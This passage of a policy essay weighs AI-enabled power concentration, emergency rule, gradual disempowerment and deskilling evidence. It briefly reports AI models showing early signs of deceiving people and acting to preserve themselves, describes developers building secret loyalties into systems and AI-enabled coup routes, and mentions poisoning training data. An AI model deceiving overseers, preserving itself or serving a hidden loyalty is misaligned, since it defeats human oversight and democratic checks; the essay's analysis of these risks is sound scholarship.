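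Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns of the downsides of relying too much on governance. Bostrom also suggests milder remedies for particular dangers. For biological weapons, these include background checks on laboratory staff and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

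The hypothesis shows how emergency powers could outlast a shock even if nobody wants to be a dictator. Wars end, and epidemics usually subside. The kind of vulnerability Bostrom describes ends only when somebody invents an affordable protection or society loses the ability to do the dangerous thing. If neither happens, the reason for the emergency remains. But citizens can't use the hypothesis to judge whether their own government faces such a danger or merely claims to, and the evidence might have to stay secret because what makes it frightening also makes it dangerous to publish.

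### Speed and obedience

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that rapid AI progress might tempt even a democratic government to concentrate power. He told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that there is perhaps a 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within five years, meaning a runaway loop in which AI systems create more capable AI systems. Technology might then advance about ten times as fast as it has historically. Political crises might speed up with it, in which case a day spent on a cabinet decision would be equivalent to ten days now.

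One response is to hand decisions to a single trusted leader, which Davidson calls extremely dangerous. He would rather have AI advise legislators and negotiate draft agreements between governments faster than people could, with people making the final decisions. Both the 50 per cent and the tenfold acceleration are his own estimates. If progress is slower, parliaments will have time to meet, and this argument for bypassing them mostly disappears.

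In his work on AI-enabled coups, Davidson explains how a leader might enforce emergency rule after declaring it. Today a president needs hundreds or thousands of people to carry out her decisions. Soldiers must refuse an illegal order, and officials who doubt that a surveillance programme is lawful can question or delay it. AI could be different because its makers may be able to program it to obey completely. Davidson compares it to a gun, which shoots whoever it is pointed at. If a leader replaced enough officials and soldiers with such systems, nobody would be left to refuse or delay her orders.

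In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on her power. He calls the last autocratisation, a term political scientists use for any decline in a country's democratic attributes, sudden or gradual. Developers could also build secret loyalties into a system, so that it served one person while appearing to serve everyone.

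None of the three needs a crisis, and someone planning a military coup might prefer a calm period. A crisis helps the elected leader most, because it gives her a respectable reason to replace slow and argumentative officials with obedient software. Few people will object to faster emergency services during an emergency. She would still need software good enough to do the officials' jobs, which is hard to introduce in a hurry, so the danger is greatest where the state has already automated much of its work for ordinary reasons. For the same reason, Davidson thinks it is critical that AI systems that replace officials should not obey every instruction.

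It is less clear that a leader could count on AI systems to obey. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told New Humanist that current models show early signs of deceiving people and acting to preserve themselves. This might make a cautious autocrat hesitate to stake her rule on such systems, but others might still try.

### Crises that compound

The five-link chain begins with one large shock. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, shows how a society could get into similar trouble through several smaller shocks. His assumptions are moderate by the standards of the subject: no single actor dominates the world at the outset, change stays slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools, and no AI system pursues its goals without limit.

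In his model, AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and accidents. These harms will interact and do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The total could be an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent dystopian dictatorship as well as human extinction.

The interaction claim carries most of the argument. Bales supports it by describing four ways in which some harms could weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest:

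- Inequality and unemployment could undermine the social contract and lead to unrest, perhaps even to coup attempts.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 did when it left British hospitals little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Rich people could insulate themselves from the harms in private hospitals and gated communities, and so lose interest in fixing them.
- Disinformation and rapid change could leave people unable to agree on what is happening.

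Exhaustion matters most for emergency rule. A court that hears three urgent cases in a year can give each proper attention, but one that hears thirty may approve the last few with little scrutiny. Repeated emergencies also tire journalists and opposition politicians.

Bales explains in a note how an exhausted state could still become an all-powerful one. AI might first leave the state with little capacity, and that weakness could then allow an authoritarian coup whose leaders use AI to build up a great deal of capacity. He doesn't estimate how likely this is. He also says that he concentrates on how things could go wrong and leaves aside most of AI's benefits, including the chance that it strengthens cyber defence more than attack. He compares this to the work of NASA engineers, who study how a mission might fail without claiming that it will. The model is a good reason to look out for interactions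 between crises, but it can't show that the bad interactions will outweigh the good ones.

### Exploiting a crisis and overreacting to one

Some leaders would use an AI crisis as an excuse for emergency rule. In a story in Martin's report, an alliance of powerful interest groups exploits people's fear of advanced AI while selling governments the surveillance systems that will keep the alliance in control. Martin describes the fear as rational, and the danger in the story is real, but the alliance does not particularly want the danger to end.

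Other leaders would be sincere. Martin's survey also covers surveillance that is necessary at first, to stop rogue actors from using dangerous AI, but then spreads to purposes nobody originally intended ("mission creep"). The New Humanist essay, which is mostly about sincere people, expresses concern that preventing extinction has become a "sacred value" for some campaigners, so absolute that they stop weighing costs against benefits. It suggests that in a panic, experts might dismiss public consultation, judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries, on the ground that nobody can appeal against extinction. The resulting law would then remain in force after the panic faded. The essay notes that even the EU's AI Act, which went through a normal legislative process, has periodic reviews but no hard expiry clauses. It accepts that governments could also do too little, because companies lobby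 hard against regulation.

Whether a leader accepts limits on her emergency powers is an unreliable sign of whether she is merely frightened or wants power for its own sake. A frightened leader should be willing to let judges inspect her measures and to give them an end date, provided neither slows the response, while one who wants the power will look for reasons to refuse. But a sincere leader who believes she faces one of Bostrom's permanent vulnerabilities will also refuse an end date, because she doesn't think the danger will end. Her sincerity also doesn't protect anyone from her successor, who inherits the cameras and the legal powers and may have different plans for them.

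Frightened and cynical leaders also call for different defences, and a country that can't know which sort it will have needs both. Independent technical advice can calm a frightened leader by persuading her that a narrower measure would work. It won't restrain a cynical leader, so that takes courts, voters and officials willing to refuse her.

Martin, however, rates stable global totalitarianism as moderate to high in severity but low in plausibility, partly because totalitarian states are rare, and considers a marginal increase in authoritarianism more likely. Martin says these ratings rest on intuition. Historical data are a better guide to how often real emergencies have damaged democracy.

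### A crisis as the only opening for AI governance

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House, see an opportunity in the same kind of event. In March 2026 they judged binding international rules on frontier AI to be close to impossible. The United States and China put national advantage first, smaller powers care more about gaining access to the technology than restricting it, and companies vastly outspend their regulators. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which the researchers say is less than the major private labs spend in a week.

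A crisis could break this deadlock by making inaction worse than cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, and they call their approach second-best to agreement in advance. But they think a crisis will produce some kind of governance, and that its quality will depend largely on preparation. They draw on three cases.

Wilkinson and colleagues use the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 as their example of success. More than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared, and banks failed in many countries at once. Central banks and finance ministries responded with emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts. Lasting reforms followed, including the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues credit four conditions: the harm hit all the major economies, people understood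 how it spread, capable institutions already existed, and those institutions had enough authority to act quickly. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

In May 2017 the ransomware WannaCry, which locks a computer's files until the owner pays, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't reached them in time. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies afterwards, and the attack helped states clarify that hospitals are off limits. It produced few new international arrangements because, according to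 Wilkinson and colleagues, no international body had jurisdiction or a plan.

People who make this case cite COVID-19 as a warning. It killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Countries had a strong reason to cooperate, yet they argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and mostly acted alone, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement power. The pandemic agreement that governments later adopted omits important commitments, such as fair access to vaccines, or makes them non-binding.

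These cases are a reasonable argument for preparing early, but weaker evidence that an AI crisis would go well even with preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues chose only three cases, and chose them for variety, so the cases can't show how often crises lead to good rules. An AI crisis could easily resemble COVID-19 more than the banking collapse. Its cause might be obscure, because companies hold most of the information about how their systems fail. The harm might fall on one great power but not its rival, and each would have reasons to blame the other.

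### Where the two views agree

Both sides think that a crisis weakens the usual vetoes and concentrates authority. Wilkinson and colleagues list emergency powers among the reasons the financial rescue worked, while people who fear emergency rule see the weakening of vetoes as the danger. Both could be right about the same event. During COVID-19, international cooperation failed while national governments took drastic measures at home, such as China's mandatory quarantines and restrictions on movement. A future AI crisis could likewise leave the world with no treaty and some governments with much greater powers.

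They also agree on the need to prepare. Davidson wants an international agreement ready before a coordinated pause in AI development becomes necessary, because negotiating one during a crisis would take too long. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance for much the same reason, and they want governments to prepare domestic contingency powers with defined triggers, judicial limits and strict transparency. Bales concedes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

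It is still disputed whether the authority is given back afterwards. Wilkinson and colleagues say it tends to concentrate temporarily, but their best example, the financial rescue, is mixed. Critics complained that the rescue entrenched the dominance of technocrats and financial regulators. Still, those officials didn't cancel elections, and their powers were mostly over banks. A central bank may use emergency powers to rescue the wrong bank, but those powers don't let it arrest journalists. A power to suspend one dangerous AI model for thirty days would carry a similarly limited risk. But if a government could monitor everyone who might use such a model, it could turn that power on its critics long after the model was gone.

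## The case that societies will resist or adapt

Both warnings depend on people accepting what happens to them. In the drift argument, employees, voters and managers object too weakly to stop the next delegation to AI. In the emergency argument, a frightened public lets the government take extraordinary powers and then keep them. Critics think people will resist more, have more time to adjust, or gain more from depending on AI than they lose. These arguments partly conflict, since people would have less reason to resist a slow and beneficial change.

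### Drift with somebody pushing back

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that drift scenarios contain only positive feedback. Feedback is positive when a change causes more of the same, as in Grey and Segerie's loop between delegation and lost skill. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does with temperature. Jedlička finds no negative feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* or in a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, security threats and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. He complains that society in both slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

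*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) gives reasons to expect voting and boycotts to become less effective, but it covers open revolt only briefly, assuming that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. That assumption depends on the government automating its police before the unrest begins, because until then officers can still refuse orders.

Jedlička wants scenarios to include the processes through which people change what a technology does to them. One is interpretation, because people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a company may dismiss 500 people because of a bad investment, but if the public blames AI, the dismissals become part of the politics of AI. Opposition could therefore grow well before AI has replaced many workers.

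Beliefs have more effect when people organise around them. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička admits that these revolts often had only a short-lived direct effect, so they are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He thinks workers may do better this time because many of those affected are skilled professionals who are well placed to organise. But they would also face organised opponents, because companies, suppliers and employees whose incomes depend on AI would have reason to defend it. He imagines politics dividing into "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals." The loyalists would gain support as more organisations came to depend on AI.

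He also stresses path dependence, meaning that early choices narrow later ones. In 1846 the British parliament settled a fight between railway companies over the width of their tracks. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others. A law or court ruling on AI could have similarly lasting effects, but an early decision can entrench dependence on AI as easily as prevent it.

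Jedlička's point about differences between countries is more damaging to the drift thesis. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both the country's economy and its public debate. He therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds, and doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent," as Kulveit and his co-authors fear. If one country automates its water systems ten years after its neighbour, its engineers will still know how to run one by hand when the neighbour's system fails.

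Krook's last mechanisms are psychological, and they have opposing effects. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children lived with robots designed to feel warm and respond to touch. The robots could not speak, but the children bonded with them within days and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions may later defend AI. But psychologists also describe reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom. Krook's driver, whose car won't take her to a party in the rain, might learn to trust the car's decisions, or she might sell it.

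### The social singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress accelerates beyond control, perhaps through an intelligence explosion. Most accounts assume that society changes drastically then or afterwards. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a break in social dynamics that people cause because they expect the technological singularity, and it can happen before the technological singularity or without it. The reaction has to be powerful enough to redirect how companies develop AI, how people use it or how governments control it, so ordinary protest and slow regulation don't count.

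Suppose respected forecasters predict that half of all office jobs will disappear within five years. Unions could call a general strike, banks could stop giving accountants mortgages, and a new party could win an election by promising to ban office automation, all before any accountant had lost her job to a machine. If the ban worked, the prediction would turn out to be wrong because people had acted on it. Expecting automation can also deepen dependence, for example if students give up radiology because they expect machines to read X-rays.

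Jedlička predicts conflict but doesn't claim it will make anyone safe. A government might crush the unrest and entrench the existing order for decades. Revolutionaries might turn on AI companies and researchers, or people who want to restrain AI might lose to those who don't. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped earlier technological traps, but that doesn't show they would escape one involving AI smarter than people.

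He also concedes that events could follow the drift scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. This weakens his case considerably, because if a revolt came after twenty years of drift, the rebels might win control of the ministries and find that nobody in them could run the services without AI. The timing of resistance therefore matters as much as its strength, and he gives no way to predict it. Violent conflict over AI would also be a strong pretext for a state of emergency, so his argument weakens the warning about drift but lends some support to the other warning.

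### AI as an ordinary powerful technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI, though important, will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures.

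Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages through which AI comes to affect society. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model (invention). Developers build products with it (innovation), and people and firms start using those products (adoption). Their use then spreads through society as organisations, habits and laws change around it (diffusion). A more capable model directly speeds up only invention. The other stages have their own speed limits, and because AI affects people mainly when they use it, these slower stages determine how much time society has to adapt.

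Safety is one of these limits. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After enough failures like this, hospitals and their regulators become cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour for purposes such as bail and insurance, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

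Organisations also have to rearrange themselves around a new technology. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained much more when they redesigned their buildings around the production line, which also required changes in hiring, training and working habits. AI may be cheaper and easier to obtain than an electric motor, but organisations still have to adapt to it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

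Their second claim is that people can control advanced AI with fairly ordinary methods. They agree with the drift theorists that a person who must approve every decision tends to start approving without checking, or loses business to a less careful competitor. So they prefer audits, live monitoring, strict limits on what each system can access, automatic cut-offs, and designs that let people undo a system's actions. An audit might have caught the benefits agency's misreading of the law years before the court did, but it would not have brought back the thirty appeals officers unless somebody had also audited the agency's ability to work without the system.

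Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission given the military rivalry that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. They expect AI to cause serious harm, including greater inequality, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding, but think these harms are unlikely to be existential.

### What the adoption figures show

By the crudest measure, AI adoption is fairly slow but has picked up. The US Census Bureau asks employers every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any part of their business. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a November 2026 analysis of the Bureau's data by the consultant Kent Applied, reports that the share who said yes rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. An executive order then made the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence" instead, as Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S.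 Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence."* The first two results under the new wording were 24.2 per cent and, for the two weeks to 1 November, 25.0 per cent.

Three quarters of American employers would use AI in about six years if the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points a year as it did before the change, or in under three years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. Adoption usually slows once the most willing employers have adopted, so neither calculation is a forecast, but under neither would use alone take decades to spread. Employers have also stopped overestimating how quickly they will adopt AI. TechInformed reports a US government study that found businesses in 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. Late in 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over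 21 per cent were.

Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a national bank, although a society's dependence on AI comes disproportionately from its use in large firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18 per cent of firms using AI around the start of the year accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Willison calculates that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30 per cent in February to 40.7 per cent in October.

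The evidence on depth of use, however, favours Narayanan and Kapoor. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent, whereas employees expected it to raise employment slightly.

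The same gap appears among small businesses. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 owners who had been through its training programme and were probably keener on AI than most. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that 86 per cent used AI, but only 18 per cent of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, another report on the survey, puts use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, at only 18 per cent.

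Large companies are adopting AI agents faster than smaller ones. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) summarises a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent.

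All these surveys measure use, and a firm that uses AI every day may be able to drop it tomorrow. The surveys may also miss reliance that managers don't know about. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) notes that about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work in late 2025, when only about 18 per cent of firms said they used AI. Part of the difference comes from large employers, but some may come from staff using chatbots on their own initiative. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74 per cent of owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it.

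Slow adoption doesn't by itself prevent dependence. Electricity spread slowly, and rich societies now depend on it completely. Slow adoption does give societies time to train people and keep fallbacks, but that helps only if they use the time to do so.

### The laboratories' own work

The companies that build AI are adopting it much faster than their customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company accepted into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the second is based on ratings made by its own models.

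Software work is unusually easy to delegate. Programmers can often test code in minutes and discard it if it fails, Anthropic's staff understand the tool because they built it, and no regulator has to approve each change. Hospitals and courts have none of these advantages, so Anthropic's experience may be a poor guide to theirs. But the rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months shows how quickly an organisation can hand over work when it faces few obstacles.

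In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI which improves itself would still face the same obstacles in the outside world. A better design wouldn't change a hospital's procedures or give an AI system authority it lacks. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement, which they thought was nowhere near. AI research has moved in that direction since they wrote, but people still supervise it, so it isn't runaway self-improvement.

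The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects to their reasoning more generally. It accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, because low figures today are compatible with both a slow technology and the early part of a fast one. The figures are still some evidence against sudden disruption, since people who expected it have to explain why so little has appeared in the firms that already use AI.

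### Dependence as specialisation

A more optimistic reply extends the familiar case for specialisation to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most ambitious version. They argue that people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because their knowledge and technology make them powerful. On this view, AI adds to human ability, and comparing AI with an unaided person makes as little sense as comparing a crane's strength with its driver's.

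Narayanan and Kapoor also expect useful human work to survive. Automating a task lowers its price, so the valuable work becomes whatever machines still can't do. Lorry drivers, for example, also secure loads, inspect and repair their vehicles, keep food cold and deal with customers, and software that can drive on a motorway does none of this. They predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines.

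If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, dependence on AI will be as tolerable as dependence on surgeons, who also depend on the farmers and electricians they treat. The drift theorists doubt that most people will have anything to offer in return. The comparison with specialisation can't settle this disagreement, because it assumes that people will keep valuable work. Current survey evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84 per cent of the owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce. But most of those owners use chatbots, and the drift argument concerns systems that can do nearly everything a person can.

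### Does resistance change anything?

Resistance to AI has already begun. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, union campaigns, and attempts to sabotage models by planting corrupted material in their training data. He concedes that none of this is large enough to halt AI's spread, and the Census figures support this, since American firms kept adopting AI throughout 2026.

Narrow resistance to AI has achieved more than broad resistance. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use it. Their union was strong, and the studios could not yet replace them. Writers will have much less bargaining power once studios can do without them, which is a reason to resist early.

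Public opposition can also slow a whole industry, even one that is making money. Narayanan and Kapoor point to nuclear power, where fear of accidents produced a backlash in many countries that is widely thought to have badly limited the technology. Regulators took away the licence of Cruise, an aggressive self-driving car company with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, and this contributed to Cruise's decline. American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens.

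Drift theorists answer that, because of competition, resistance mostly affects which companies and countries fall behind. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that slowing AI development, if it were possible, would probably be good. A Financial Times column in The Irish Times responds that the company "is in a race" and cannot control what its competitors do.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good argument, for many industries, that regulation can stop companies from competing by neglecting safety. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators once competed this way because the harm fell on their workers and customers. Neglect stopped being an advantage once regulation made companies pay for the harm. Countries also have less reason to race than companies do, since a government that allows careless use of AI mostly endangers its own citizens. The argument is strongest when it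 is clear who was harmed by an accident and who caused it.

Their own counterexample is social media, where companies copied one another's recommendation systems, researchers still disagree about how much harm these did, and regulators were slow to act. The gradual loss of human skill looks much more like social media than like a car crash. When the benefits agency moved its last appeals officers, nobody was hurt, and its service got faster. A regulator would have had to notice that the agency had lost something valuable, and then persuade it to pay for thirty people it apparently didn't need.

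### Making emergency powers unnecessary

Kapoor and Narayanan also address crises directly. The journalist Derek Thompson praised their original essay but asked what would happen if it were wrong, and he thinks AI's dangers could justify extraordinary government restrictions on what companies release. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), sets out three features that make an intervention more extraordinary:

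- It restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

The more drawbacks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Some proponents of this case don't rule such measures out, but they think trying to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands would take a lot of money and effort and would probably fail. Controls on nuclear weapons have needed treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they work as well as they do because enriched uranium is hard to make. AI doesn't depend on anything comparably hard to make, and hostile states can match the best models within months.

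They would rather make society harder to damage, which they call resilience. If a bank's software were better protected, for example, the initial shock would be smaller and the government would have less reason to take control of the internet, which could stop the move towards emergency rule early. They concede that slow adoption gives little protection against deliberate attacks, since a criminal can do harm with an AI system without first reorganising an institution such as a hospital.

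Resilience takes ordinary government work, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. In their view, this is because the federal bureaucracy is slow and because restricting a few AI companies is easier to justify than changing society at large. If governments remain reluctant, they expect policymakers to be forced into extraordinary measures that they should have made unnecessary by investing in resilience.

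## Whether people and institutions can still work without AI

The resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend depends on people who can keep a service running while its AI system is off. According to the drift argument, such people gradually disappear because they stop practising and nobody trains successors. Researchers have begun to test this on doctors, students and programmers, and so far they have found effects in some settings but not in others. The risk is easier to demonstrate for organisations than for individuals.

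People often use "deskilling" for three different changes: losing a skill, never acquiring it, and shifting effort to other work. A translator who worked for twenty years before she took up AI may grow rusty, but some practice will probably restore her skill. A young colleague who has only ever corrected machine drafts has no old skill to recover and would need to be taught. Another experienced translator may draft more slowly than she used to because she now spends her days checking terminology and talking to clients. That shift may be useful, and her slower drafting matters only if the machine fails.

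### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, they used the system on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with those the same doctors performed without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

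Before the doctors had the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, the figure was 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Workload is a more serious rival explanation. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this increase might explain the fall in detection rates (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying. The falls were also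 largest at the two clinics with the highest earlier detection rates, as one would expect if those clinics had simply had an unusually good quarter.

The results from the AI days are a further reason for caution. With the system on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the old unaided rate, though the gap was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between patients. Still, if AI had weakened only the doctors' unaided work, the rate on AI days should have matched or beaten the old one. Haste would explain a fall on both kinds of day, but so would a general decline in the doctors' attention.

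Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. This comes closer to testing whether people can go back to working without AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the periods before and after AI.

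A modest loss of skill could still have gone undetected. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The trainees' final phase came about 17 months after their first, so they should have improved with practice anyway. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that final phase. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without, so perhaps they never relied on it.

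Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work. If that is right, people become less attentive while AI help is around and recover once it is gone, so a hospital that had to abandon its AI would perform worse for some weeks and then return to normal. But the evidence is very thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only one study that tested directly for deskilling, the Polish one. The Norwegian trial is a second, and its result conflicts with the Polish study's.

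A lower detection rate does not prove that doctors have become worse overall. In a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe one possibility as "skill reallocation." A doctor who can count on AI to flag polyps may look less hard for them and take more care to expose the whole bowel wall and decide what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need if the AI were missing or misleading. Neither study measured whether the doctors got better at anything else.

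### People who are still learning

Randomised trials give stronger evidence about people who have yet to learn a skill, though most are very short. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. Half had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports that the AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, the skill a person needs to catch an AI system's mistakes. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

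More than half of these programmers had at least seven years' experience. They still knew how to program, but they had failed to learn something new. Because programming tools change constantly, failing to learn new ones could gradually leave even a veteran unable to work alone.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions. Programmers who asked for explanations, or made sure they understood the code the AI gave them, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent, depending on their approach. Those who left most of the thinking to the AI averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. However, the programmers chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may already have been better programmers.

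Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by assigning the kind of help at random in a trial with about a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, places the trial among the strongest evidence. Ordinary access to GPT-4 raised pupils' performance on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered their later exam scores by 17 per cent, compared with pupils who had no AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice performance by 127 per cent and caused no detectable loss in the exam. The same model can therefore harm learning or leave it roughly intact, depending on how its supplier sets it up.

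AI might also make people less willing to try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), volunteers worked through fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent of them and the control group 74 per cent. But the researchers excluded people who couldn't do fractions from the control group when they failed, while such people could stay in the AI group by copying answers.

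When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment and screened out such people with a test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77 per cent. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but the difference was no longer significant. The experiment can't show that an old skill decayed, because people don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The AI group had probably missed some practice, and after losing an effortless source of answers, they may have been less willing to work for a flat fee.

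A trial with American undergraduates suggests the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards. A week later, still without AI, they scored 3.9 points higher and wrote better essays. Most of them had used AI to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays in the first session but had lost that advantage a week later.

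The students' incentives probably account for part of the difference between these trials. Contractor and Reyes told students that their performance would affect their pay, and the students all knew a test was coming. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could, and the people solving fractions earned the same whatever they did. Most workplaces are closer to the last two trials, because employers pay for the finished report and seldom check whether its author could write the next one without AI.

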